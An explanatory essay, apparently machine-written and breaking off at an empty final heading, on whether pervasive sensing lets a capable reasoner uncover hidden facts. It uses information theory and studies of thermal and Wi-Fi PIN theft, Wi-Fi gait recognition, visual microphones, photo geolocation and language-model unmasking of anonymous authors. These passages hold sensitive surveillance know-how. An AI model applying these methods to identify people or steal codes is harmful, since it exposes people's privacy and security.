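# Whether pervasive sensing could reveal hidden facts to a capable reasoner, and the physical limits on it

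## What does it mean to recover a hidden fact?

Pervasive sensing is recording by so many sensors that most human activity is within range of at least one. Physicists, security researchers and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much a capable reasoner could learn from it. Some expect that almost nothing about human affairs would stay hidden. Others point to limits that intelligence cannot remove, such as instrument noise, the finite speed of light and the fading of old traces.

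In this debate, a hidden fact is one that someone tries to keep private or that no one recorded, such as the code to a safe or what two people said on a walk in 1950. An observer is a reasoner together with the sensors and records it can use. The definition includes these because even a brilliant reasoner with no data about the walk is no more able than anyone else to work out what was said.

### Four steps

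Recovering a hidden fact takes four steps. First, the fact must leave a trace, which is any physical difference an event makes to its surroundings that an instrument could in principle measure. Then a sensor must capture the trace, the record must reach a reasoner, and the reasoner must decode it.

Someone typing a code into a cash machine leaves grease and warmth on the keys, and anyone with a clear view can film their fingers. Covering the keypad with one hand defeats the camera at the capture step, because the fingers still move but the camera can't see them. The keys stay warm afterwards, though. Mowery, Meiklejohn and Savage, in *Heat of the Moment*, had 21 people type random codes on a plastic keypad and then filmed the keys with a thermal camera. A minute later, their software could still identify the right set of keys for about half of the codes. On a metal keypad the attack hardly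 worked, because the metal conducted the heat away within seconds and its surface reflected thermal radiation like a mirror.

The last two steps can also fail. A thief who films a cash machine all day has recorded the codes, but still has to find them in hours of footage. Sorting it by hand is tedious, so Mowery and colleagues wrote software to do it.

A fact stays hidden only if every available route to it fails at some step. The customer's hand blocks the camera but not the heat, and a metal keypad protects only against the heat route. Better reasoning directly fixes only the decoding step, and there is nothing to decode if the trace never arose or no sensor caught it.

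### How much a trace gives away

Information theory uses bits to measure the information needed to recover a hidden fact. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so recovering a random four-digit PIN, which is one of 10,000, takes about 13.3 bits.

Suppose greasy smudges mark only the 1, 4, 5 and 8 keys. The owner of a four-digit PIN must have pressed each of them once, in one of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Log₂ 24 is 4.6, so the smudges have supplied 8.7 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. A PIN with a repeated digit can be slightly safer. Mowery and colleagues count 36 possible codes when three keys are marked, because the observer does not know which digit occurs twice, but two marked keys leave only 14.

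Mutual information is the average of this gain over all the codes that the owner might have chosen. Write X for the PIN and Y for the set of marked keys. H(X) is the uncertainty about the PIN before anyone looks at the keypad, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Of the 10,000 PINs, 5,040 have four different digits, 4,320 have three, 630 have two and 10 have one. Averaged over all the PINs, the uncertainty left after seeing the smudges is 4.8 bits, so the mutual information between PIN and smudges is about 8.5 bits.

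Could a sufficiently clever reasoner work out the order from the smudges? It could not, if the smudges really are the same for every order. The codes 1485 and 8541 then leave identical marks, and any method of turning marks into a guess must produce the same guess for both. The general form of this point is the data processing inequality. Let Z be any conclusion that the reasoner draws from Y alone. Z can depend on the PIN only by way of the smudges, a relation that mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, and it follows that

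I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, slides for an information theory course at Duke University, puts it plainly: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." In the proof, the information that Y and Z together carry about X equals both I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). I(X;Z|Y) is zero because Z adds nothing about X once Y is fixed, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative. Therefore, I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

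The inequality applies to the transmission of a record as well as its interpretation. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a report passing through twenty successive witnesses, each with a 9/10 chance of being right. By the end, the probability that the report is right has dropped below 1/8. A listener who has only the final version cannot recover the lost information by reasoning.

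### What a second trace adds

A reasoner could still learn the order of the digits, but the missing 4.6 bits would have to come from a source other than the smudges.

One source is background knowledge. If the marked keys are 1, 4, 8 and 9, an observer who knows that many people use a year of birth will try 1948 and 1984 first. That knowledge comes from other people's habits, and it means the PIN never held the full 13.3 bits for this observer.

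The other source is a second trace. Keys cool after a finger leaves them, so the last one pressed tends to be the warmest. In one thermal image from Mowery and colleagues, the code was 1485, and the 1 and the 4 appeared to have been pressed before the 5 and the 8. If that reading is right, it cuts the possible orders from 24 to four, and the uncertainty from 4.6 bits to two. In practice the clue is weak. Both the software and a human reviewer recovered the exact order far less often than the set of keys.

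Grease smudges sometimes show the order of touches. In *Smudge Attacks on Smartphone Touch Screens*, Aviv, Gibson and colleagues photographed phones unlocked by swiping a pattern across a grid of nine points. Where the finger changes direction, the later stroke smears over the earlier one, and the sequence was plain to see in many of the photographs. Treating smudges as having no order is therefore a simplification that suits tapped keys. Whether a smudge preserves the order depends on the surface and the finger, not on the reasoner's ability.

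Adding a variable never lowers the mutual information with the thing sought, a rule that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize as "More data", more information. Xie's slides include an example with two independent coin tosses. Seeing one coin gives an observer no information about the other. But if the observer already knows the total number of heads, seeing one coin provides half a bit of information about the other on average, because half the time the total is one and either coin then determines the other. A person who judges secrecy one sensor at a time will miss that a record can be uninformative by itself but informative when combined with another.

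*AirKey* (2026) describes such a combined attack on six-digit PINs. A moving hand disturbs Wi-Fi signals, and two presses of the same key disturb them similarly, so the attacker can see which positions in the PIN share a digit without knowing any digit. For the PIN 313866, the matches between the first and third presses and between the fifth and sixth stood out clearly. There are 203 possible patterns of repetition, and the paper reports that knowing the pattern leaves 4,926 candidate PINs on average. The timing of the presses also gives a rough indication of the distance between keys, and combining it with the pattern reportedly leaves a few dozen candidates.

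The figure of 4,926 overstates how much the Wi-Fi trace narrows the search. It is a million PINs divided by 203 patterns, which treats every pattern as equally common, but most random PINs fall into the larger groups. A PIN with six different digits leaves 151,200 candidates, and weighting each pattern by how many PINs share it gives an average of about 38,000. The timing clue therefore has to rule out more candidates than the paper's average would require, and it assumes that the owner types from muscle memory.

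### A good guess and a certain answer

An observer who has narrowed a PIN to 24 candidates may not need to narrow it further. If the machine allows three attempts, the chance of getting in is one in eight. Mowery and colleagues point out that this is plenty for a thief with hundreds of stolen cards, who can move on whenever an account locks. A burglar at one particular door would most likely fail. Whether 4.6 bits of remaining uncertainty counts as success therefore depends on the observer's goal.

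Published success rates depend on what a study counts as success and what information it gives the attacker. *PINsight* (2026), another study of PIN theft through Wi-Fi, counts an attack as successful when the correct six-digit PIN is among the hundred likeliest candidates. This narrows a million possible PINs to a hundred, which leaves 6.6 bits of uncertainty if the hundred are equally likely. The study also gives its hypothetical attacker the exact timing of every keystroke and the identity of the device, to test the decoding step alone.

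Fano's inequality, which Xie's slides also prove, uses the leftover uncertainty H(X|Y) to set a minimum on the probability of a wrong guess. In its simpler form, that minimum is (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ N, where N is the number of possible values. A sharper form gives the exact figure for the keypad, where 24 orders are equally likely and any single guess has a 23 in 24 chance of being wrong. The probability of error can reach zero only if the leftover uncertainty does. Laplace gives an example with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. The chance of drawing black from urn C is 1/3 to someone who knows only that, 1/2 to someone who also knows that urn A is white, and 1 to someone who knows that A and B both are. Only the observer's information differs between these cases, and in most real cases the observer doesn't have enough of it to bring the probability to 1.

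### Three kinds of observer

How much an observer could recover depends heavily on what kind of observer is assumed, and people who argue about this often switch from one kind to another without saying so.

Laplace's demon is the most powerful reasoner considered here. It knows the microstate of the universe, meaning the exact state of every particle, and the laws that govern the particles, and it can do the calculation. For such an intellect, Laplace wrote, "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers named it a demon. Laplace added that the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from it, and the rest of his book is about probability, which people use to reason without the full facts.

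*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power and memory as one likes, that is still "bound by the physical laws of our universe". This unlimited reasoner has to learn about the world through instruments, which physics limits to finite precision.

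The limited observer is short of sensors, energy and time as well. Every observer that anyone could build belongs here.

The unlimited reasoner may be unable to recover facts that the demon could, such as the words of a burnt letter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, notes that the microscopic laws of physics are reversible and never destroy information. In principle, then, the words are still there in the ash, the smoke and the light of the fire, and the demon could run the equations backwards to read them. The unlimited reasoner has only the part of that final state that its detectors recorded. In a reply to a reader, Aaronson says that with partial data chaos, the rapid growth of small uncertainties, will often put the interesting details of the past out of reach "regardless of how much computing power you have". Heninger and Johnson argue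 similarly that even if exact data gave exact predictions of the future, approximate data would not give approximately correct ones for long. The continued existence of the information therefore means that the demon could recover the letter, but is not by itself evidence that anyone else could.

An observer with limited computing power can recover even less than the unlimited reasoner. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits that look random. If the key is 128 bits long and enough output is available, the unlimited reasoner can try all 2¹²⁸ keys (about 3 followed by 38 zeros) and see which one fits. An observer with realistic computing power and no key cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from noise. Cryptographers have not proved that such generators exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

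*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this gap. It argues that standard information theory assumes observers with unlimited computation, and that for a bounded observer, computation can create usable information. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with only the rules, trained by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman skill that no short look at the rules would give. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much anyone can extract from a record. A bounded observer usually extracts less than that maximum, so more thinking can help. With the tapped keypad, more thinking doesn't help, because the most anyone can do is narrow the code to two dozen orders, and a child with a pencil can do that.

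If the unlimited reasoner cannot recover a fact, therefore, neither can a limited observer with the same instruments or worse. Heninger and Johnson make this point about anything less intelligent than their superintelligence. But if the demon can recover a fact, it does not follow that either the unlimited reasoner or the limited observer can.

### Omniscience, and something less

Literal omniscience would include the state of every particle. Based on the textbook value for water's entropy, specifying the microstate of one gram at room temperature would take roughly 4 × 10²³ bits. Near-omniscience is the ability to answer almost any question about human affairs. Those answers contain far less information because they don't include the state of every particle. A four-digit PIN, for example, is 13.3 bits.

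An argument can thus rule out literal omniscience without ruling out near-omniscience. Heninger and Johnson's title denies literal omniscience. Their argument counts against near-omniscience only where small uncertainties grow until they affect something people care about. They think this is likely for some human behaviour, but say that the question is partly unsolved.

Retrodiction is inferring a past state from a present one, and prediction is inferring a future state. The demon would find the two equally easy. They differ for any other observer because only past events can have left traces. An observer might recover a PIN typed yesterday from its traces, but would have to infer the PIN someone will choose tomorrow from its causes.

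A reasoner can sometimes infer a hidden fact from its causes alone. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that if the past fixes a future decision, someone who observed the past could work out the decision without observing it, just as anyone can say what a clock will show in an hour. Aaronson agreed that the problem was real. Someone who studied a couple before they had a child might well foresee a genetic condition in that child. He doubted that anyone could do the same by studying the child's ancestors a thousand years earlier, because the best available method would be to simulate many possible futures for the whole population, and the results would not single out one identifiable person. Pervasive sensing helps more with recovering past facts than with predicting future ones. If a camera was running at the time, answering a question about the past may only require searching the footage,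 while predicting the future still requires inference.

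## Why might sensors everywhere leave almost nothing hidden?

In *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, a writer who goes by the name Vaniver expects cheap machine intelligence to bring three changes: people will record far more, process far more of what they record, and interpret it with far more skill. Together with some older arguments about surveillance, the case for near-omniscience runs as follows:

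1. Almost everything people do leaves several traces.
2. Sensors become cheap and common enough to record most of those traces.
3. Cheap intelligence reads every record and joins the ones that concern the same person or event.
4. Clues that are weak alone become strong in combination.
5. Therefore, an observer with access to the records can recover most of the facts that people try to hide.

An observer is much more likely to discover an event that leaves several traces. Suppose a secret meeting leaves twenty traces, any one of which would reveal it, and the observer has a one in five chance of catching and reading each. If those chances are independent, the meeting stays secret with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

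The claim that acts leave traces is mostly about physics. The claims about sensors and software are forecasts, which depend on prices, laws and what people choose to build. The claim that clues combine is mathematical, but we need data to find out how much a particular set of clues reveals together.

### Traces and the sensors that record them

A person who crosses a room pushes the air, warms it, presses on the floor and changes how light falls on the walls. Physics guarantees some difference like this, but the difference may not distinguish the fact an observer wants from its alternatives. The smudges on a tapped keypad, for example, are the same for every order of digits. Unspoken thoughts are harder to infer. Vaniver points out that a standard camera can measure a heartbeat from the faint flushing of a face, and that changes in heartbeat are informative about thoughts. These changes are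 a weak clue, though, because guilt, attraction or climbing stairs can each make a heart race.

The forecast that sensors will record most traces depends on their falling cost. Vaniver writes that any shopkeeper can afford a camera facing the street, and that a network of such cameras could cover nearly the whole city, whereas no city could afford a police stakeout on every corner. Brin reported in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), that the price of a camera disguised as a household object had already fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. Some services also produce records as a by-product. Brin mentions a Swiss telephone company whose computer logged billions of customer movements a year, each accurate to within a few hundred metres.

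In an online discussion in 2025, a researcher asked whether "perfect surveillance" was inevitable, meaning a continuous public broadcast of everything that all 8 billion people see and hear. One participant thought something close to it was very likely unless technology regressed or strong privacy laws survived. Another rejected the word "inevitable" and expected surveillance to keep increasing without ever becoming perfect. They estimated that they spent over half their time outside easy camera range and about half out of microphone range, though not always at the same times. Even within range, they said, the recordings were poor and hardly anyone combined them.

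That is one person's guess about one life, and a commuter in a dense city might give a much lower figure. Still, it shows how much recording would have to grow. The researcher conceded that neither collecting the data nor joining it was a solved problem, but thought the remaining work was often routine rather than new science. Even so, the forecast depends on whether anyone would want such a system. In the researcher's own example, there might be no technical obstacle to hiring 10,000 drone pilots to watch a city, yet no city had done it.

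### Why a society might choose to be watched

Brin describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. He thinks one or the other is coming because laws cannot keep out devices that get smaller and cheaper every year. The rich, the police and the technically skilled will have them anyway, and he suggests that the main effect of privacy laws may be to "make the bugs smaller", a phrase he takes from the novelist Robert Heinlein.

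Brin expects the cameras to come regardless, so he wants everyone to have access to them. He argues that freedom depends on being able to hold powerful people to account, and that mutual visibility can even protect privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because others would notice. If the law required paper screens between tables, a voyeur could poke a hole and stare without being caught. In a later reply to the security writer Bruce Schneier, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin added that markets, science and democracy work better when their participants know more.

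In Brin's preferred city, however, homes are off limits, so much of private life goes unrecorded. His argument therefore supports near-omniscience about public places more than about homes.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a system that would follow people indoors. He imagines that someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials anyone can get. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. States would therefore have to detect their preparations and step in.

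Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the feed in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. People could take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which would include most indoor spaces. Bostrom thinks falling prices may soon make such a system affordable.

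He thinks society might drift into it because letting others collect information is convenient, or a disaster might frighten states into building it quickly. A reliable system would take years to build, but the warning before an attack might last only hours or days, so a state that wanted this protection would have to build the system before it knew of a specific threat. Garfinkel, in *The future of surveillance*, also links dangerous technology to surveillance, but more cautiously, writing that it is "not entirely impossible" that some future technology would be this dangerous, and that people would then probably want much more effective surveillance.

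Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits of mass surveillance outweigh the dangers, which he says include entrenched despotism and timid conformity. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Brewer (2022) opposes it in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that even well-run surveillance with democratic consent would limit free thought and might erode trust. A society could accept her case about the harms and still build the system out of fear. Her claim about motives is more relevant to the forecast, because the fear that drives Bostrom's scenario might never arise if few people would use a catastrophic weapon.

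Vaniver expects fear of terrorism and of war between great powers to bring mass surveillance into use, with less urgent uses following. One reader asked why easier access to information for one purpose should remove the legal barriers to using it for another. The question is fair, since governments sometimes do limit a power to the purpose for which they took it. Vaniver's prediction is a political judgement that no physical law supports.

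Encryption can make a message unreadable in transit, but cameras could still capture it as someone writes or reads it. Reason's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a review of Brin's book, cites the technologist Mark S. Miller and the legal scholar David Friedman for the view that privacy is increasing greatly online and decreasing greatly in the physical world. Brin and Bostrom both reply that physical surveillance can undermine digital privacy. Brin imagines a wasp-sized drone that sticks to the ceiling and films every keystroke. Bostrom notes that authorities who could see everyone's screens would not need to break encryption.

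### Reading and joining the records

Until recently, most records stayed private because examining them took too much human attention. Vaniver gives the example of a murder in Los Angeles. Detectives could in principle check the phone records of everyone in the area, but they would waste many hours on people with no connection to the crime. If software can check records at a small fraction of the cost, it may make sense to look at a hundred times as many. Software that recognizes faces and gaits could likewise follow whole crowds from one camera to the next.

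Software can also get more out of each record. Vaniver cites a 2018 study in which Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to judge sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. The network was right about 80% of the time and human judges about 60%, where guessing would have scored 50%. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, 80% accuracy supplies 0.28 bits of information and 60% accuracy supplies 0.03. The network got nearly ten times as much information from the pictures as people did, though still well short of the one bit needed to settle the question. Critics attributed the result mainly to styling choices. If they are right, people could hide the clue by changing how they present themselves.

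One reader of Vaniver's essay recalled joining records to find his target in a university game, in which some fifty students had to "kill" assigned targets with toy weapons. The organizers announced the targets at nine in the morning. He found his target's Facebook page, learned what she was studying, looked up the timetable for that subject and guessed which lectures were compulsory. He caught her leaving one at ten. He had not placed any sensors, and none of the records was secret.

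These records were easy to join because they were all public. But shop cameras, phone records and bank statements belong to different owners, and in the United States the police generally need a warrant to look at someone's phone records. Cheaper intelligence makes records easier to join but does not give anyone permission to see them. The researcher who asked about perfect surveillance argued that this protection weakens over time. Thieves who break into one collection will have reasons to break into the next, and copies accumulate because their holders have little incentive to delete them. Another participant expected thieves to keep what they stole to themselves, with only occasional public leaks.

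### How weak clues add up

The claim about combination is easiest to check for identifying a person. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9). A clue that fits a fraction p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits. When clues are independent, their fractions multiply, so their bits add.

Suppose an observer learns that an unknown person lives in a particular town of 8,000 people. About one person in a million worldwide lives there, so this fact provides 19.9 bits of information. The person's sex adds 1 bit and their birthday 8.5, for a total of 29.4 bits, which leaves about eleven candidates. If the town's ages are spread evenly over eighty years, the year of birth adds another 6.3 bits. Together, these facts will usually identify one person, though none of them is much of a secret.

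The four clues come to almost 36 bits, more than the 33 needed to single out one person on Earth, but there is still about a one in eight chance that someone else in the town fits them all. Clues worth exactly 33 bits would leave, on average, roughly one other person on Earth who matched by coincidence, and cutting that average to one in a thousand would take about ten more bits. In *Uniquely Me!*, Hayes (2014) reports a warning from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University that nobody can prove a combination of traits is unique without a "perfect population register" listing those traits for everyone, and such registers seldom exist.

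Ordinary technical details can distinguish a web browser from most others. The digital-rights group EFF found that the short text a browser sends to identify its version carried about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, so only one in 1,500 other users would share it. Adding details such as plug-ins and installed fonts raised the total to at least 18.1 bits, according to a summary of the study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, so at best one in 286,777 other browsers would match. If each person on Earth had one browser, this would still leave about 28,000 candidates, and the observer would need another 15 bits from elsewhere to identify the right one.

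Correlated clues supply less than their separate values suggest. If A and B are two clues, the bits they supply together are

log₂(1/p(A)) + log₂(1/p(B|A)),

where p(B|A) is the share of people fitting A who also fit B. Berke and colleagues (2025) collected browser details from 8,400 users, of whom 11% were Hispanic. Learning that a random user in the sample is Hispanic therefore supplies 3.2 bits. But among users whose browser language was set to American Spanish, more than 45% were Hispanic. An observer who already knows the language setting gains less than 1.2 bits from the same fact.

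Hardware details overlap too. In the same data, screen resolution carried 5.5 bits and the name of the graphics hardware carried 6.8. Together they would supply 12.3 bits if they were independent, but a phone's model largely determines both. If the graphics hardware always determined the screen resolution, the pair would supply only 6.8 bits. Adding up the bits from hundreds of sensors can therefore greatly overstate what an observer knows.

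### From a name to a secret

Identifying someone lets an observer join records that were previously separate, and some of those may bear on what the person is hiding. But identity alone does not reveal the secret, and information about one question does not automatically help answer another. An observer may have far more than 33 bits of information about who two people are, and a record of where they walked, but no information about what they said.

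Failures to capture traces can also be correlated. The 1% chance that the secret meeting escapes notice assumes that each of its twenty traces is captured or missed independently. But two people who meet in a field, with their phones at home, may avoid every sensor at once. If half of all such meetings are beyond the reach of any sensor, and the other half leave twenty independent traces, about 51% stay secret. Adding cameras where there already are some would barely change that figure.

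## What can sensors and inference already reveal?

Researchers have tested several of the traces that the case for near-omniscience relies on, but in many of their experiments the observer chooses from a list of known candidates that always includes the right answer. An open search is harder because the answer could be anyone, including someone the observer has no data about.

### Recognizing people by Wi-Fi

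Anyone who walks through a room disturbs the radio waves between a Wi-Fi access point and its connected devices. The body absorbs part of the signal and scatters some of the rest, and the effect changes with each step. Many phones and laptops routinely measure this effect, because a modern access point steers its signal towards each device and needs regular reports on how it arrives. The devices send those reports unencrypted, so a Wi-Fi receiver in range can record them without the network's password.

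In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking back and forth through a room and obtained usable reports for 161 of them. A single walk produced about forty reports over roughly four seconds. They trained a neural network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the right walker 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower for a device in the neighbouring room, and the network still recognized people who hurried or carried a crate.

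The network might have learned to recognize something about the session, such as a moved chair, instead of the person. To check, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. Even with two guesses, it picked the person who had just left or was about to arrive only 2.3% of the time. Furniture is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the network could still have relied on shoes or clothes. Each person took part for at most an hour, so they probably wore the same outfit for the training and test walks. The researchers had also told participants not to wear skirts, heels or baggy clothes, and they list long-term reliability as an open question.

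The method failed when the training data came from a different position. A network trained on one device's reports and tested on another's was usually right less than 5% of the time, though accuracy passed 25% when the two devices were mounted one above the other. An observer therefore needs earlier recordings of the same person from nearly the same position, and a way to identify that person. Todt and colleagues imagine a state that uses phones to make the identification. If a dissident carries a phone past a café on ordinary days, the state can link the phone to the dissident's gait, then recognize the gait on the day of a protest, when the dissident leaves the phone at home.

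The network in the experiment also had to choose one of 161 people, so it would have identified a stranger as one of them. That choice takes only 7.3 bits, so the result does not show whether a gait carries the twenty bits needed to pick one person out of a million.

### Sound and pulse from video

Sound makes objects vibrate, and the vibrations slightly change the light that reaches a camera. In 2014, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues used this effect to recover sound from video, a technique they named the visual microphone. The main difficulty is speed, because a camera has to take at least two pictures per vibration. Video at 60 complete frames a second can therefore directly follow only 30 vibrations a second, while speech includes frequencies of several thousand. Some later systems use an event camera, in which each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen rather than once per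 frame. *Event Topology-based Visual Microphone for Amplitude and Frequency Reconstruction* (2025) describes one such system. Another, *EvMic* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2025), also projects a grid of laser light onto the object to make its movements easier to see.

*Event2Audio* (2025) compares ways of recovering speech from a vibrating loudspeaker. A high-speed camera and an event camera without a laser both recovered frequencies up to about 1.1 kHz and lost much of the detail above that. A traditional telephone line carries frequencies up to about 3.4 kHz, and listeners still confuse "s" with "f" on it. Adding a laser preserved more of the high frequencies. A loudspeaker's membrane is an easy target, though, because it moves to produce the sound, whereas a glass on a table moves only because sound has reached it. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) combines vibrations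 from several points on a surface, guided by how that surface naturally vibrates.

Software can read a pulse from the faint flushing of a face by averaging the skin's colour over many pixels and looking for a rhythm in the range of human heart rates. Protopopov (2025), in *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, reports a mean error of 1.95 beats per minute. He notes that earlier methods, tested on people who kept fairly still in constant light, lost accuracy in more realistic conditions.

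A camera can measure pulse with a small average error and still be far off at some moments. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025) compared a camera's pulse readings with a pulse oximeter's once a second, 4,440 times in all, on one participant. The camera was off by about two beats per minute on average, but the range expected to contain 95% of its errors extended eight to ten beats in either direction. The participant's pulse stayed between 58 and 85, so someone who always guessed 71 would never have been wrong by more than 14 beats. The camera did follow the rises in pulse when the participant took deep breaths.

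### Where a photograph comes from

A photograph may show road markings, plants, building styles and the lettering on signs, all of which vary from place to place. A model that has learned from many photographs with known locations can combine these clues to estimate where a new one was taken, much as a well-travelled person would. This is an open search, but unlike a search for a person, it always has a correct answer, because every photograph was taken somewhere.

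*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, on collections of pictures. The model placed 60% of the pictures in one collection within a kilometre of their true location, but only 12.5% in another. A random point on land would be that close about once in 47 million tries. Averaged across the study's collections, the model's accuracy was 62% for the country and 32% for the city. The gap between collections means that no single accuracy figure applies to photographs in general, since a street corner with a shop sign contains more clues to its location than a close-up of a lawn. Newer models may well do better.

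*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models with players of GeoGuessr, an online game of working out where a street scene is. A model that could consult Google Street View had a lower median error than the top tier of players, although it saw only three views and they saw the whole panorama. The model had less to consult in rural areas, where Street View has less coverage.

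### Who wrote an unsigned text

Spelling, punctuation, sentence structure and choice of subject can help identify a writer. A language model, an AI system that learns by predicting huge amounts of text, has processed much of what people publish under their own names. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, while two rival models guessed other writers. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) relays a similar account from the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little, though in one case it named two other members of the online chat group that the text came from.

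Stories like these can mislead. A reader of *Claude knows who you are*, a post on LessWrong, suggested that a thousand people might try such a test every week and that only the ten who succeeded would write about it. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the poster reported that the next model, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never identified them. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to decline, and one thought it was less capable overall.

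Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. One of them had helped run ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 unpublished anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers. He gave several models one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Guessing at random from the full list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

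Success depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer, which it rated from 0 to 3 based on each reviewer's name. It correctly attributed 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. In a separate test on 1,258 recent Reddit comments, the model named the right account for 31%. The figure was 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts in the same Reddit community over the previous year, and 2% for accounts with none. Like Wi-Fi recognition, the method needs earlier samples with a name attached.

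More computation helped most with writers the model knew slightly. Its accuracy on those Reddit accounts rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to around 40% at the highest. It named about 90% of very familiar accounts at any setting, but only 8% of unfamiliar ones even at the highest. The model also did better with longer texts, identifying the writer of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

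Desai and colleagues also tried to separate subject matter from the rest of a text. They gave another model, Opus 5.5, five keywords about each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two people who work on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the figure was 76%. Much of the success therefore came from knowing who works on what, a clue that remains even if a writer disguises their style.

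Some texts identify their authors more directly, for example by citing the author's own work. Among 1,559 published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and for 17% of the others. In one successful case, it listed these clues as decisive: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. It is hard to know whether such explanations describe how a model reached its answer. The reasons Piper received were often nonsense, so she suspects that models invent them afterwards.

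### Matching an account to a person

A pseudonymous account usually contains more than one text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to link such accounts to people. The system summarizes an account's posts as a profile of jobs, places and interests. It then converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates. A model picks the most likely candidate or declines to answer. Finally, the system estimates how likely the match is to be right.

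The researchers report recall, the share of true matches that the system finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. A stricter threshold for answering usually raises precision and lowers recall. Starting from 987 profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, the system searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

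At 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 27% with 100 million candidates, over a thousand times more than they tested. The amount of shared material mattered more. In a separate test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, recall at the same precision rose from 3% when the two halves of a user's activity shared one film to 48% when they shared ten or more.

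Lermen and colleagues also tried an open search, in which a model with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from profiles stripped of names and links. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while the researchers estimate that a human investigator might need hours. They think the model mostly used signals that a skilled investigator would also recognize, so its advantage was being faster and cheaper.

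These users were easier to identify than most, because all of them had publicly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. People who want to stay anonymous presumably reveal less. In a more realistic test, the researchers used the model to try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. They judged nine of its identifications correct and two wrong, though they could not fully verify the matches.

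### Laboratory results and working systems

The systems that already track large numbers of people mostly rely on identifiers designed to be unique. In *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, Vaniver mentions electronic toll tags, whose records sometimes reveal where people travel, and Flock, a company whose surveillance network American cities are debating joining. Each number plate is unique, so a camera only has to read it to identify the car.

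Wi-Fi recognition is further from use. The access points are already in homes and cafés, but Todt and colleagues demonstrated recognition only in a laboratory. Todt told Physics World that a trained model could identify someone in a few seconds. That does not include the work of collecting recordings labelled by name to train the model. A new standard, 802.11bf, will build sensing into Wi-Fi, and the researchers called for it to include privacy safeguards, according to their institute in Karlsruhe, KIT (2025).

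Author identification is much closer to everyday use because it needs no special equipment. Desai and colleagues used commercial models that anyone can pay for. Even the two Claude models that refused most often did so for under 2% of texts.

### Searching for rare targets

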